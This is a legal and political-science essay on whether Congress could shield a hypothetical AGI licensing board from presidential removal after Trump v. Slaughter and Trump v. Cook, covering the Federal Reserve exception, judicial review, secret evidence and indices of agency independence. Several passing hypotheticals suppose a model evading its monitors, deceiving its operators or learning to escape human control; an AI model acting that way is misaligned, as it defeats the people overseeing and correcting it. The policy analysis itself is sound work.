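Mark MacCarthy criticizes the decision but expects it to increase presidential power only slightly. In *The Supreme Court's Decision in Trump v. Slaughter is Misguided* (MacCarthy, 2026), he argues that presidents already set the direction of independent agencies by nominating members and choosing leaders. He adds that presidents have long been able to dismiss the head of the Food and Drug Administration. They mostly left drug approvals to its scientists out of custom, not because the law required it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The End of Independent Agencies* (2026), a column on a blog written mostly by law professors, observes that commissioners now tend to vote in party blocs and that chairs usually step aside for a new president.

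Others expect more to change. Kettl (2026), in *Slaughter and the expansion of presidential power*, sees the end of a century of independence for regulators and perhaps the start of a broader reshaping of the executive branch. The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Rules That Independent Agency Commissioners Can Be Terminated* (2026) notes that Trump had already ordered independent agencies to submit major rules for White House review, and that he can now dismiss a commissioner who refuses.

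If MacCarthy is right about existing agencies, the majority exaggerated the problem, because presidents already had much of the control they wanted. An AGI board could be different, because Lumiere's commissioners would choose their own chair and serve for fourteen years, which would block the two means of control that MacCarthy describes. The power to dismiss commissioners would then matter much more than it does at the FTC. A new board would also have no tradition of presidents not interfering with its scientists.

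Congress can still limit what a president gains by dismissing board members. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests requiring a minimum number of members, or more than a simple majority, before a commission can act. If the licensing board needed five votes out of seven and no party could hold more than four seats, the president's party could not approve a model alone. However, the National Law Review reports doubts about whether such party limits are still enforceable.

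Rules like these also let a president stop a board from working. After *Slaughter*, Trump removed all the remaining members of the Election Assistance Commission. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, this may leave the commission unable to help states run elections. The usual statute for temporary appointments does not let presidents fill vacancies on such commissions, so the seats can stay empty until the Senate confirms someone.

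If the president dismissed three members of the licensing board, leaving four when the law requires five, the board could not act. Under a rule that lets companies release a frontier model unless the board objects within 90 days, every new model would go through, so a president who wanted faster development would have a strong reason to disable the board. Congress could remove that incentive by requiring a licence before release, but the same dismissals would then block every new release, so a president could use them to stop the industry.

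## Could an AGI authority claim the Federal Reserve's exception?

A president could remove every member of the licensing board but could not do the same to the Federal Reserve's governors. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the governors' for-cause protection by five votes to four, on the same day it ended that protection at the FTC. The Fed has seven governors with staggered fourteen-year terms and controls its own budget. The licensing board would copy all of these features, so its supporters would ask for the same protection.

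### The attempt to dismiss Lisa Cook

Lisa Cook joined the Fed's Board of Governors in 2022, and her current term runs to 2038. On 20 August 2025 William Pulte, who heads a federal housing agency, posted a letter accusing her of mortgage fraud. He said that in 2021 she had claimed two homes at once as her main residence, which can get a borrower a cheaper loan. Less than half an hour later Trump posted that Cook "must resign, now!!!", and on 25 August he sent her a letter dismissing her for cause. No president had tried to dismiss a governor before in the Fed's 111-year history.

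Cook sued, and a district court ordered that she keep her seat during the case. The government asked the Supreme Court to suspend that order. The government's lawyers accepted that Congress could protect governors from dismissal over policy. But they argued that courts could not review the president's reasons, that almost any concern about a governor's conduct was reason enough, and that no court could keep Cook in office during the lawsuit. Chief Justice Roberts wrote for the majority that accepting any of these arguments would leave governors with hardly any protection.

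The majority decided the case on procedure. Before dismissing a governor, the president must explain the evidence, give her a way to respond and set a deadline. An exchange of letters would be enough, but a social media post would not. The justices did not decide whether Cook had committed fraud or whether that would justify dismissing her, and Trump may try again if he follows the procedure. Roberts said that the cause must be substantial. Courts should ask how serious the misconduct is, how closely it relates to the job, and whether the president really wants a "more congenial" replacement. Otherwise a president could use some past misstep against any governor, and governors would be aware of that threat when they voted.

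If Congress could protect AGI commissioners from dismissal at all, they would probably be entitled to the same procedure as Fed governors. Lumiere's draft would protect them slightly more, because it lists the only permitted grounds for dismissal, and Roberts refused to limit "cause" at the Fed to such a list.

### From the Bank of North America to the Fed

The government had not disputed that the governors' protection was constitutional, but Justice Clarence Thomas did, in dissent. Roberts answered him with history.

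During the Revolutionary War, Congress printed so much money that it became almost worthless, and George Washington feared a mutiny in the army. Congress then gave a new Bank of North America the job of maintaining a sound currency. The government owned part of the bank, but its directors answered only to private shareholders. The First Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States on similar lines in 1791. Hamilton wanted private directors because he thought the mere suspicion of political manipulation would ruin the bank's credit, especially in a crisis, when the public needed it. Congress let the charter lapse in 1811, regretted it, and created the Second Bank in 1816. The president could appoint and remove only five of its 25 directors.

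The Second Bank ended after Andrew Jackson vetoed its renewal in 1832, and the country had no central bank again until 1913, after five financial panics. Roberts treated the Fed as the successor to the early banks. He accepted that it is more powerful than they were but did not think the tradition had to stay "trapped in amber". He cared about the principle that politicians should not interfere with monetary policy.

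Thomas thought the comparison failed because the early banks did not regulate other banks or officially set monetary policy. The Fed's board can fine banks up to $1 million a day for breaking its reporting rules, bar individuals from working in banking and set the fees on debit-card payments. The Fed's architect, Paul Warburg, modeled it on the German central bank and mocked the American tradition. Thomas would have avoided the constitutional question by reading the statute as requiring no hearing. If he could not avoid the question, he would have struck down the protection.

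Justice Amy Coney Barrett saw "serious tension" with *Slaughter* and asked how history could support both its categorical rule and an exception to it. She added, citing the legal scholars Aditya Bamzai, Aaron Nielson and Lev Menand, that the Fed differs from the early banks more than the majority acknowledged. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Gorsuch, objected to deciding so much on an undeveloped record. The lawsuit was 21 days old when it reached the Court, and the record did not even contain the mortgage applications. Neither Barrett nor Alito said that the Fed's protection was unconstitutional.

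Only Roberts and Brett Kavanaugh were in the majority in both cases. Sotomayor, Kagan and Jackson would let Congress protect the FTC too, so they would probably accept a protected AGI board, which would then need two more votes. Roberts and Kavanaugh have at least accepted an exception for the Federal Reserve, so the board's lawyers would have to persuade them that AGI is enough like money to qualify for it.

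### The case that AGI is like money

An AGI authority would have some room to argue for the exception. In *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court left open whether presidents must control functions that people outside the executive branch have traditionally performed. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes the Fed as the only exception so far and suggests that the justices might look for founding-era parallels if other officials claim an exception.

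The board's lawyers' best opening argument would be Hamilton's point about suspicion. A banknote is useful only if people trust whoever issued it, and the same is true of a safety licence. Suppose the board licenses a model to run hospital equipment, and the owner of the company that makes the model is one of the president's donors. If hospitals suspect that the donation bought the licence, they will have to test the model themselves or do without it, even if the board's decision was honest. Foreign governments that had relied on American licences might start demanding their own tests. Hospitals and foreign governments would have less reason for suspicion if the president could not dismiss the board.

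The political temptations are also similar. Hamilton wanted directors who could resist "momentary exigencies", and a president who is behind in the polls might gain from a hasty AGI release much as from low interest rates. Kavanaugh feared that even brief uncertainty about the Fed's status could cause turmoil in the world economy, and abrupt political changes in the control of AGI might do comparable damage. The lawyers could also argue that if the Fed may use powers nobody imagined in 1791, the same principle should cover an unforeseen danger.

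These are good reasons for Congress to want an insulated board, but a comparison with the Fed's main features suggests they are much less likely to qualify it for the Fed's exception.

| Feature of the Fed | Licensing board | Operating board |
|---|---|---|
| A founding-era forerunner | None | None, though the early banks also ran a business |
| A function traditionally outside the executive | No | Perhaps, for running a system; no, for licensing or seizing one |
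| A part-private structure | Only if AI companies had a share in it | Only if Congress gave it private shareholders |
| Harm from the mere suspicion of political control | Yes | Yes |

In the Patent Act of 1790, the First Congress let the secretary of state, the secretary of war and the attorney general decide which inventions deserved a patent. The president could dismiss all three. A patent is not a safety licence, but given this precedent, lawyers defending an AGI authority's independence would have trouble showing that the founders wanted to keep judgements about technology away from the president.

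The licensing board's daily work would be a bigger problem, because *Slaughter* treats making rules for companies and deciding whether they have complied as executive. The Fed does this too, but Roberts upheld the Fed with its existing enforcement powers. In a footnote, the Supreme Court added that it was not suggesting Congress could give the Fed new regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy". So Congress could not safely avoid the problem by having the Fed license AI.

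Some of the Fed's existing powers are hard to classify as monetary policy or something else. The Fed lends to sound banks in a panic, so it needs to know which banks are sound, and this connects bank supervision to its monetary role. Regulating debit-card fees has no obvious connection of that kind. Barrett asked whether such powers are grandfathered in. If so, they keep their protection because Congress granted them early enough, and an AGI board created now would be too late to qualify on the same basis.

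The lawyers might argue from the Constitution's text instead. It gives Congress, not the president, the power to coin money and regulate its value, so Congress arguably has more freedom to decide who manages the currency. But this argument would help the Fed much more than an AGI board, because Congress would regulate AI mainly through its power over interstate commerce, which is also the basis for the FTC.

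Hamilton's point about suspicion applies well to AGI, but it also applies to too many other cases. Voters who suspected that a president controlled the agency overseeing elections would have at least as much reason to worry as a bank's creditors. If suspicion were enough, the exception would restore much of the protection that *Slaughter* had just taken away. Sotomayor asked why the principle should stop at monetary policy, and the majority did not give her much of an answer. She sees the principle's breadth as a reason to protect more agencies, but a justice who agrees with *Slaughter* has reason to keep the exception narrow.

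Copying the Fed's part-private structure might help in court, but it would make the democratic objections worse. Commercial banks own the twelve regional Reserve Banks, whose representatives vote on interest rates alongside the Fed's governors. The AI equivalent would be regional institutes that the frontier developers own and whose representatives help set the safety tests. Voters who already dislike a board they cannot remove would object more if the companies had votes on it.

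### An AI corporation might have a better claim

Part of the operating board's work would be closer to what the early banks did than any of the licensing board's work would be. Thomas quotes Hamilton's assurance that the First Bank's powers would "only concern the disposition of its own property". A corporation that owned the most capable AI system, sold its services and licensed nobody would fit that description better than the Fed does. Roberts noted in *Slaughter* that Congress has chartered many bodies with no sovereign power, including Georgetown University and a society of florists.

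The operating board would still not qualify for the exception, because it would also license other companies. The AI corporation would probably lose its protection too if it took on government work, such as deciding benefit claims or defending military networks. Until then, a court might see it as only a business using its own property. The courts could therefore allow more insulation for a body that has the world's most powerful AI system than for one that checks whether such systems are safe, because the legal test depends on whether a body gives commands to private parties, and an organisation with AGI might not need to.

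### A board that only investigates and reports

Congress could probably protect the members of an AGI board from removal, without comparing the board to a bank, if it had only powers to investigate and inform. Roberts accepted in *Slaughter* that some offices have no executive power at all, and cited *Buckley v. Valeo*, a 1976 decision about the Federal Election Commission. The justices in that case distinguished the power to take people to court from powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may simply help Congress to legislate. However, Roberts declined to say exactly where executive power begins.

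The comptroller general, who runs Congress's audit office, is a model for this. He can be removed only by impeachment or by a joint resolution of Congress, passed after a hearing and for one of five stated causes.

A reporting board could test models, hold hearings, publish its findings and recommend new laws, but it could not set binding tests, refuse a licence, halt a training run or sue a developer. If a company refused to hand over a model, the board would have to ask Congress for a subpoena or ask the Justice Department, which the president controls, to go to court.

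Suppose the board finds that a new model can disable a port's machinery. It could warn the public that afternoon without asking the White House. Port operators could tighten their security, insurers could raise their prices, and Congress could call the company's executives to testify. But the company could release the model anyway. Publicity also works badly when the likely victims are not the company's customers, or when the warning tells criminals what the model can do.

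Congress might try to fill this gap by banning the release of any model that the board reports as unsafe. Such a report would then block the release, and the board would probably lose its protection. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court considered a law that required the president to make spending cuts calculated by the comptroller general. The Court held that the comptroller general was executing the law, which an officer removable by Congress may not do.

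Congress could more safely assign the finding and the decision to different officials. The board would report, free of presidential control, whether a model had failed its tests. The secretary of commerce, who answers to the president, would then have ten days to accept or reject that finding in public. The board's role would suit an unelected body fairly well, since measuring a model against a fixed threshold came closest to passing Tucker's tests. The arrangement would also address much of Hamilton's concern about hidden responsibility, because voters would know when an administration had overruled the testers.

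The drawback is that a determined president could overrule the board every time. A published finding might embarrass a president who wanted a quick release before an election, but it would do much less to stop one who wanted to use the model against opponents. Such a president might also keep the board's testers away from the model.

### Is history a good reason to exempt one institution?

People who welcome the Fed's exception may still find it strange that the Fed keeps its independence partly because Hamilton's generation had a national bank. That standard lets an old institution adapt to modern conditions but prevents voters from creating a new independent one for a danger the founders never faced. An ordinary statute probably could not create an insulated licensing board, even if large majorities in both houses of Congress wanted one.

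Relying on history has some merit because it narrows judges' options. If they asked which agencies were important enough to deserve independence, they would be making a political choice, and each would have a different list. But judges still have to choose which history counts. Americans also let the First Bank's charter lapse, re-elected Jackson after he vetoed a new charter for the Second Bank, and then went about eighty years without a central bank. Thomas complained that the majority's account of this period casts the "common people" as the antagonist.

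A long history also doesn't show that people who live under the Fed today have good reason to accept its power. Critics can point out that when the Fed raises interest rates to control inflation, some people lose their jobs while savers benefit, and nobody elected the officials who decide how much to raise them. The Fed's defenders can reply that the public can judge the results and Congress can take the power back.

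Supporters of an AGI board cannot settle this dispute by pointing to the Fed. They lose their best example if the Fed's critics are right. Even if its defenders are right, the board would still have to meet the same standard, and its results would be much harder to judge than the Fed's.

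## Can courts hold an insulated AGI authority to account?

A company that the licensing board turned down could sue, even if no politician could overrule the board. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a 1946 law that governs most federal agencies, people harmed by an agency's decision can ask a federal judge to set it aside. The judge can examine four things, some more strictly than others.

| What the judge examines | A question about the licensing board | How strictly |
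|---|---|---|
| The meaning of the statute | Does "risk" include mass unemployment? | She decides for herself |
| The board's reasons | Why did the board discount a failed test? | The decision must be reasonable and reasonably explained |
| The facts | Did the model really evade its monitors? | The board needs adequate evidence, not proof |
| The procedure | Did the board hear the company first? | She enforces the steps that the law requires |

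She may not cancel a licence merely because she would have refused it.

### Who decides what "unreasonable risk" means?

Suppose Congress lets the board halt any AI system that poses an "unreasonable risk", and the board halts a model because it would put two million people out of work. The company argues that Congress was thinking of accidents and attacks.

Between 1984 and 2024 the board would have had a good chance of winning. Under the *Chevron* doctrine, a judge first asked whether Congress had clearly settled the question. If it had not, she had to accept any "permissible" reading by the agency, even if she preferred another. The justices who created the doctrine defended it partly on the grounds that filling gaps in a statute takes policy judgement, and that the agency answered indirectly to the people through the president. The second argument would have applied less well to a board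 insulated from elected control.

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that every statute has a single best meaning, which judges must find for themselves, and that agencies have "no special competence" in resolving ambiguities. Under this ruling, a judge would decide whether "risk" covers unemployment.

Agencies still have some influence over how their statutes are interpreted. A judge may still give weight to an agency's reading if it is thorough, well reasoned and consistent over time. Congress can also expressly let an agency define a term. Roberts cited a nuclear safety law that requires companies to report any defect that could create a "substantial safety hazard", as defined by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. If Congress wrote "unreasonable risk, as the board defines it by regulation", the board could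 choose the definition, and a judge would check only that the board stayed within the authority Congress granted and reasoned properly.

Even without such a clause, words like "appropriate" and "reasonable" can leave an agency some flexibility. So the judge might decide what counts as a risk, but let the board decide whether a 1% chance of disaster is an unreasonable risk.

It is hard to predict where judges will draw that line. *National Environmental Policy Act* (2025), a comment in the Harvard Law Review, points out that the justices have treated the meaning of "modify" and "tangible object" as pure questions of law, but have let an agency judge whether a report is "detailed" enough. The comment calls that choice "unmoored from any guiding principles". Since *Loper Bright*, the choice can decide the case, but it used to matter less. One study cited in the comment found that judges upheld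 two agencies about 64% of the time whether they were reviewing interpretations of law or policy choices.

If Congress expressly authorized the board to define unreasonable risk, that would protect the board in court, but it would raise the same democratic objection as telling the board only to keep AGI "reasonably safe". Congress could weaken that objection by listing the harms that count and letting the board set a threshold for each.

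### Why judges defer to scientific predictions

Most of the board's decisions would depend on predictions about what a system will do, such as whether it will evade its monitors once millions of people are using it. Judges are especially reluctant to second-guess an agency's predictions of this kind.

The leading case is *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. NRDC*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1983. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had drawn up a table of the environmental effects of nuclear fuel to use when licensing power stations. The table assumed that buried waste would not leak. The commission admitted that this assumption involved substantial uncertainties, but thought them too small to affect any single licence. Its staff calculated, for example, that a meteor large enough to damage a repository would hit a given square kilometre once in 50 trillion years.

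An appeals court rejected the assumption because it prevented anyone from weighing the uncertainty when deciding on a licence. The Supreme Court reinstated it, noting that the figure had a limited purpose and that the commission had deliberately overestimated other releases in the same table. It added that a court must generally be at its most deferential when an agency makes predictions in its own field "at the frontiers of science". The United States still has no permanent repository for spent fuel from its power stations, so nobody has yet tested the prediction.

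A forecast that an AGI system will not deceive its operators is at least as close to the frontiers of science.

The Supreme Court reaffirmed this deference in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry oil out of Utah. Its environmental report ran to more than 3,600 pages with appendices, but did not fully analyse the extra drilling and refining the railway would encourage. An appeals court cancelled the approval, and the Supreme Court reversed that decision without dissent. Justice Kavanaugh wrote for five justices that judges should accept an agency's choices within "a broad zone of reasonableness", including how far to trace indirect effects. Courts need not cancel an approval because of a flawed report unless there is reason to think a better one might have changed the agency's decision.

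Parts of that ruling apply only to the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires agencies to study environmental harm but not to prevent it. Congress could require more of an AGI board. But courts' deference to agency predictions is a general rule of administrative law, so the board would benefit from it under almost any statute.

It is sensible for a judge to defer to the board's predictions, because she has no better way to predict what a new model will do. But she may also defer on values. If the board licensed the model that finds security flaws by relying on the middle estimate of hospital break-ins, a judge who accepted that figure would also be accepting the board's decision about how much uncertainty hospitals should bear. She could overturn a licence if the board had ignored the range of estimates, but probably not if it had mentioned the range without discussing it further.

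### How much power can Congress hand over?

The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, and under the nondelegation doctrine Congress may not simply hand that power to an agency. In practice, Congress only has to give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court has not struck down an act of Congress on this ground since 1935, according to The Daily Signal's *Supreme Court Delays Delegation’s Reckoning for Another Day*.

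The latest attempt concerned fees that subsidise telephone and internet service for poor and rural Americans. According to SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the justices ruled six to three that Congress had given enough guidance to the commission that runs the scheme. They also accepted the commission's use of a private company, because the company gave only non-binding advice. An AGI board could probably use private auditors too, if it made the decisions itself. Even an instruction to keep AGI "reasonably safe" might survive, although Justice Gorsuch, who dissented, has long wanted a stricter rule. The Constitution therefore does little to stop Congress from giving the board the vague mandate that democrats have most reason to dislike.

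The major questions doctrine is a more serious obstacle. Judges applying it expect clear permission from Congress before an agency makes a decision of vast economic or political significance. If the statute expressly lets the board halt a training run, a single halt should survive a challenge on this ground. But if the board used its power over "unreasonable risk" to stop all frontier training for two years, the companies would argue that Congress had never approved a general moratorium.

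The justices disagree about how much weight the doctrine should have. In February 2026 they ruled six to three that an emergency-powers law did not let President Trump impose tariffs, but only three of the six relied on the doctrine. Supporters of democratic control may welcome a rule that returns the largest decisions to elected legislators. The drawback is that Congress may be unable to agree on an answer while the companies keep training their models.

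The licensing board would probably have to sue in federal court to fine a company for lying about its test results, and a jury would decide whether the company had lied. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a hedge fund manager accused of fraud was entitled to a jury when the Securities and Exchange Commission sought a civil penalty. The board could probably still refuse a licence or halt a run by itself, because neither involves such a penalty. A jury would at least bring ordinary citizens into a process that otherwise includes very few.

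### What if the board halts a run on secret evidence?

Suppose a company is two months into a training run that costs $10 million a day. The authority's board orders a 45-day halt, citing a classified report that a foreign government has been copying the unfinished model. The company denies that this has happened.

The company can sue because the order names it and costs it money. Its investors and future customers would find it harder to sue, since their losses are less direct.

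The judge could read the classified report in private if the government let her, but the company might see only a summary. In a similar dispute in 2012, President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to give up wind farms near a naval site in Oregon. Almost two years later, a federal appeals court ruled that Ralls had a right to see and answer the unclassified evidence, but no right to see the classified evidence. Under that rule, the AI company's engineers could not tell the judge that the stolen files belonged to an old model they had already published. She would have to notice the mistake herself, while deferring to the board's technical judgement.

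The government might also refuse to show the report even to the judge by invoking the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. The head of the department that controls the information must claim the privilege. For an intelligence report, that official answers to the president, so a board the president could not dismiss might still need the president's help to defend its order. Without the report, the judge might lift the halt for lack of evidence, or dismiss the lawsuit because the government could not defend itself without revealing the secret.

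Congress could reduce the problem by letting lawyers with security clearances read the evidence on the company's behalf. Britain uses special advocates this way, but they generally cannot discuss the case with the person whose interests they represent once they have seen the secret material.

The company would probably get a first ruling within weeks if it asked for an emergency order, but a final ruling would take much longer. Within weeks of her dismissal, Lisa Cook won an order keeping her at the Federal Reserve, but the Supreme Court took another nine months to decide whether that order should stand, and the main lawsuit was still unfinished then. In *Seven County*, the final decision came nearly three and a half years after the railway's approval, and construction had still not begun.

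A 45-day halt would end long before any appeal. Judges sometimes decide a case even after the halt is over if the same dispute is likely to recur, and their ruling would at least guide the board next time. But the halt would already have cost the company $450 million, and the company cannot recover damages under the Administrative Procedure Act.

### What if the board lets a dangerous run go ahead?

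Now suppose the board licenses the run even though its own testers warned that the system might learn to escape human control. The company has no reason to sue, and perhaps nobody else can.

A person who sues in federal court must show a concrete injury that has happened or is imminent. A small chance of catastrophe, shared by the whole population, may not qualify. A rival of the licensed company could more easily show an injury, such as lost customers, but it would be suing to protect its sales and might want the same licence for itself.

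The wording of a statute can also limit who may sue. In *NRC v. Texas* (2025), Texas and a local landowner challenged a Nuclear Regulatory Commission licence to store spent nuclear fuel in west Texas. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that neither could sue, because the statute allowed only parties to the licensing proceeding to do so. Texas had only submitted comments, and the commission had refused to admit the landowner as a party. The Court did not decide whether the commission had the power to issue the licence. Congress could avoid this result for AGI by letting outside researchers or state governments join the board's proceedings, though they would still have to show an injury.

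A challenger who got into court would then face the deference described above. *Repealing Environmental Law's Magna Carta Amidst the Devolution of Environmental Law* counts eighteen Supreme Court cases under the National Environmental Policy Act, all of which the environmental plaintiffs lost. They had won each case in the lower court, however, and such victories can delay a project for years. A three-month training run may be over before any judge rules. The judge could then forbid the company to release the model, but could do little if someone had already stolen it.

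The challenger would be even less likely to win if companies could train a model unless the board objected. The challenger would then be contesting the board's failure to act rather than a licence, and since 1985 judges have presumed that they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. Requiring a licence before training starts would give outsiders a decision to contest.

Courts, like congressional committees, would therefore hear more complaints that the authority was too cautious than that it was careless, which would give commissioners who fear lawsuits a reason to grant approvals.

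### Are judges any more democratic than commissioners?

Federal judges serve for life, and voters cannot remove them either. An opponent of insulation could fairly object that judicial review adds a second unelected body to oversee the first.

Defenders can reply that the judge is enforcing limits set by elected legislators. The justices took this view of their role in *Baltimore Gas*, writing that Congress, the agencies it had empowered, state legislatures and ultimately "the populace as a whole" should decide how far the country relies on nuclear power. The Court's task was to check that the agency had followed the law.

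Judicial review is a good reply to the democratic objection when the law is clear. If Congress forbids the release of any model that fails a certain test, and the board licenses one anyway, a judge who cancels the licence is enforcing a decision that elected representatives made. Without judicial review, the board could ignore its statute until Congress managed to pass another.

The argument that courts can hold the authority to account is less convincing when the law is vague. Chief Justice Roberts argued in *Loper Bright* that finding the best reading of an ambiguous statute is legal work, not policymaking. Justice Kagan, who dissented, thought that Congress's instructions sometimes don't settle the question. If Congress never considered whether "unreasonable risk" includes unemployment, a judge who decides that it does or doesn't is making AI policy, and voters have even less influence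 over that judge than over a commissioner whose term will eventually end. Congress can correct the judge's reading only by passing a new law, so it may last for years.

Judicial review also cannot help voters who dislike a lawful policy. Suppose most of the country wants frontier training to slow down, but the board approves every application that its statute allows. Courts would uphold those approvals as long as the board followed every procedure and explained its decisions carefully.

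## How can one tell whether a body is independent in practice?

The arguments so far assume that the licensing board would be as independent as its statute says, but it could be more or less independent in practice. Political scientists distinguish de jure independence, which a body's founding law gives it, from de facto independence, which it has in practice. Custom can protect a body that the law does not, as it did the scientists who approve drugs at the Food and Drug Administration. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, by contrast, has recently lost much of its independence, although Congress never voted to end it. If a president could control the licensing board despite the law, the objection that voters cannot control it would be weaker, but so would the hope that it could refuse a licence to the president's friends.

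### Scoring the law

In *Policy credibility and delegation to independent regulatory agencies*, Gilardi (2002) adapted an index designed for central banks to fit any regulator. The index has 21 questions in five groups, covering the agency's head, its board members, its relations with government and parliament, its money and organisation, and its powers. Each answer is scored from 0 (least independent) to 1 (most independent). Gilardi averages the scores within each group and then averages the five group scores. He concedes that any weighting is arbitrary and says he chose equal weights for simplicity.

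Scoring the licensing board requires a few more details about its statute. Suppose the president nominates the members, the Senate confirms them, and the members elect one of themselves as chair for the rest of that member's term. Members cannot serve a second term or hold another government job. The statute declares the board independent but does not require nominees to be independent. The board reports once a year to the president and Congress, for information only, and controls its own budget, organisation and staff.

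| Group | Scores | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Chosen by the members, 1.00; removable only for cause, 0.67; no other government job, 1.00; no second term, 1.00; independence not required of candidates, 0.00 | 3.67 ÷ 5 = 0.73 |
| Members | Fourteen-year term, 1.00; chosen by president and Senate, 0.75; removable only for cause, 0.67; no other government job, 1.00; no second term, 1.00; independence not required of nominees, 0.00 | 4.42 ÷ 6 = 0.74 |
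| Relations with politicians | Independence stated in law, 1.00; report to the president, 0.67; report to Congress, 0.67; only courts can overturn decisions, 1.00 | 3.34 ÷ 4 = 0.84 |
| Money and organisation | Outside funding, 1.00; own control of budget, 1.00; of organisation, 1.00; of staff, 1.00 | 4.00 ÷ 4 = 1.00 |
| Powers | Sole regulator of frontier AI, 1.00 | 1.00 |

The board's score is (0.73 + 0.74 + 0.84 + 1.00 + 1.00) ÷ 5, or 0.86. This leaves out the length of the chair's term, because that would depend on which member the others chose. Whatever that item scored, the total would stay between 0.84 and 0.87.

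That is very high compared with existing regulators. Gilardi scored 33 regulators in seven European countries, and the Belgian and Italian energy regulators scored highest, at 0.75. Where a ministry regulated directly, the score was 0. In *The independence of regulatory authorities*, Gilardi and Maggetti (2010) describe a later, larger sample with a median of 0.46 and a maximum of 0.83. They add that legislatures usually give more independence to regulators of energy and telecoms than to regulators of food safety or the environment. An AGI board has more in common with the second group.

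Protection from dismissal affects the index less than American lawyers would expect. After *Trump v. Slaughter* the president could probably dismiss all seven members at will. That lowers two of the items from 0.67 to 0, but the board's total score falls only from 0.86 to 0.81, which is still higher than that of any of the 33 European regulators. If Congress instead kept every protection but let the board only investigate and report, the score for powers would fall from 1 to 0 and the total to 0.66, even though no politician would have gained any control over the board. Anyone who quotes a single figure for a board's independence should therefore say how much of it comes from the board's protections and how much from its powers.

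One solution is to measure different kinds of independence separately. *What Makes an Agency Independent?* (Selin, 2015) records 50 structural features of 321 American federal agencies and uses a statistical model to place each agency on two scales. The first measures limits on whom politicians can appoint to run the agency, and the second measures limits on their power to review its policies. A rule that no party may hold more than four of the licensing board's seats would belong on the first scale, and a right to issue safety tests without White House approval would belong on the second. The distinction is useful because a president who cannot choose the commissioners may still be able to block their rules, or the other way round.

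Another solution is to derive the weights from the data. Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, reworked Gilardi's index by estimating how well each item separates agencies with more legal independence from those with less. They dropped the question about powers, which they consider a separate matter, and the questions about who makes the appointments. A ban on the agency head holding other public offices counted more than twice as much as the rule on dismissal, and the source of funding counted for very little. These weights reflect which rules tend to appear together in statutes, not which rules would stop a determined president. Economists who built a new legal index for central banks in 2024 took their weights from a survey of 87 people, mostly governors and general counsels. Such people should know which rules matter, but they also have reason to favour the ones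 that protect them.

### Watching who leaves

Independence in practice is harder to observe because a politician who leans on a regulator rarely leaves a record, so researchers look for indirect evidence. In *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (1992), Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti compiled a legal index for 72 countries and added three measures of actual independence: how often each central bank changed its governor, a questionnaire answered by specialists in 23 countries, and a composite measure.

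Hanretty and Koop applied the idea of counting departures to regulators, using the careers of 321 chief executives at 87 agencies in 17 Western European countries. Their turnover measure is 1 divided by a chief executive's average years in office, so an agency whose heads last five years on average scores 0.2. A second measure, vulnerability, is the share of changes of government followed within six months by a change of chief executive. They combined the two to estimate each agency's practical independence.

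Some of the cases included in the numbers are blatant, as when the new Greek government replaced the entire board of the financial markets regulator after the March 2004 election. Most are quieter, as when Portugal's government declined to reappoint the head of the competition authority after he quarrelled with ministers over his treatment of former state-owned utilities. Few governments dismiss a regulator outright, because most chief executives resign first or do not get another term.

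Counting departures can mislead because an obedient chief executive may stay for decades. Hanretty and Koop checked for this and found only 26 who had lasted twelve years or more. The biographies they examined did not suggest obedience. Gordon Borrie, for example, ran Britain's Office of Fair Trading for sixteen years, mostly under Conservative governments, and later entered the House of Lords as a Labour peer. This is reassuring about Western Europe, although obedience is hard to detect from a biography.

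Departures would be a poor guide to an American AGI board in any case. A new board would have no history, and after four years it might have seen only one change of president, so its vulnerability score could only be 0% or 100%. A chair who stepped aside for a new president but stayed on as a member would also make the board look more vulnerable than it was. A count of departures would also not capture the threat to Lisa Cook, who kept her seat at the Federal Reserve, even if her colleagues now worry when they vote that their own old mortgage applications could be used against them.

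Interviews and surveys can reveal some political pressure that doesn't show up in departures. Gilardi and Maggetti list signs such as frequent contacts between regulators and politicians, political influence over the agency's budget, partisan nominations and people moving between politics and the agency. But the people who know most about such pressure often have reasons to deny it, so a commissioner who gave in to the White House is unlikely to say so in a questionnaire.

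### Does legal independence produce the real thing?

*De facto independence after delegation* (Maggetti 2007) compares law and practice at 16 Western European agencies using fuzzy-set analysis. Each agency gets two scores from 0 to 1, one for how fully it belongs to the group of legally independent agencies and one for how fully it belongs to the group that is independent in practice. An agency that scores much higher on law than on practice is evidence that legal independence isn't sufficient for independence in practice, and one that scores much higher on practice is evidence that it isn't necessary.

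Maggetti found that legal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. According to his later work with Gilardi, Sweden's financial regulator had strong legal protection but much less independence in practice, while its competition authority was more independent than its statute suggested. Across the 16 agencies studied, differences in legal independence accounted for only about 5% of the differences in practical independence from politicians, a relationship so weak that it could easily be chance. Practical independence was more closely associated with an agency's age and with the number of "veto players", meaning parties or institutions that must all agree before policy can change. A regulator will often escape punishment if, for example, three coalition partners have to agree on it.

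Hanretty and Koop reached a more favourable conclusion about the law, finding that agencies with more legal independence did have more in practice, once they allowed for the number of veto players and the strength of the rule of law in each country. The effect was modest. An increase of one standard deviation in legal independence, roughly the gap between an ordinary agency and a well-protected one, raised practical independence by about a quarter of a standard deviation. A similar increase in the rule of law, about the difference between Spain and Britain, had by far the largest effect. They calculate that the Greek financial regulator would become as independent as its German counterpart only if Greece became as law-abiding as Norway and also gave the regulator some of the strongest legal protection in the sample.

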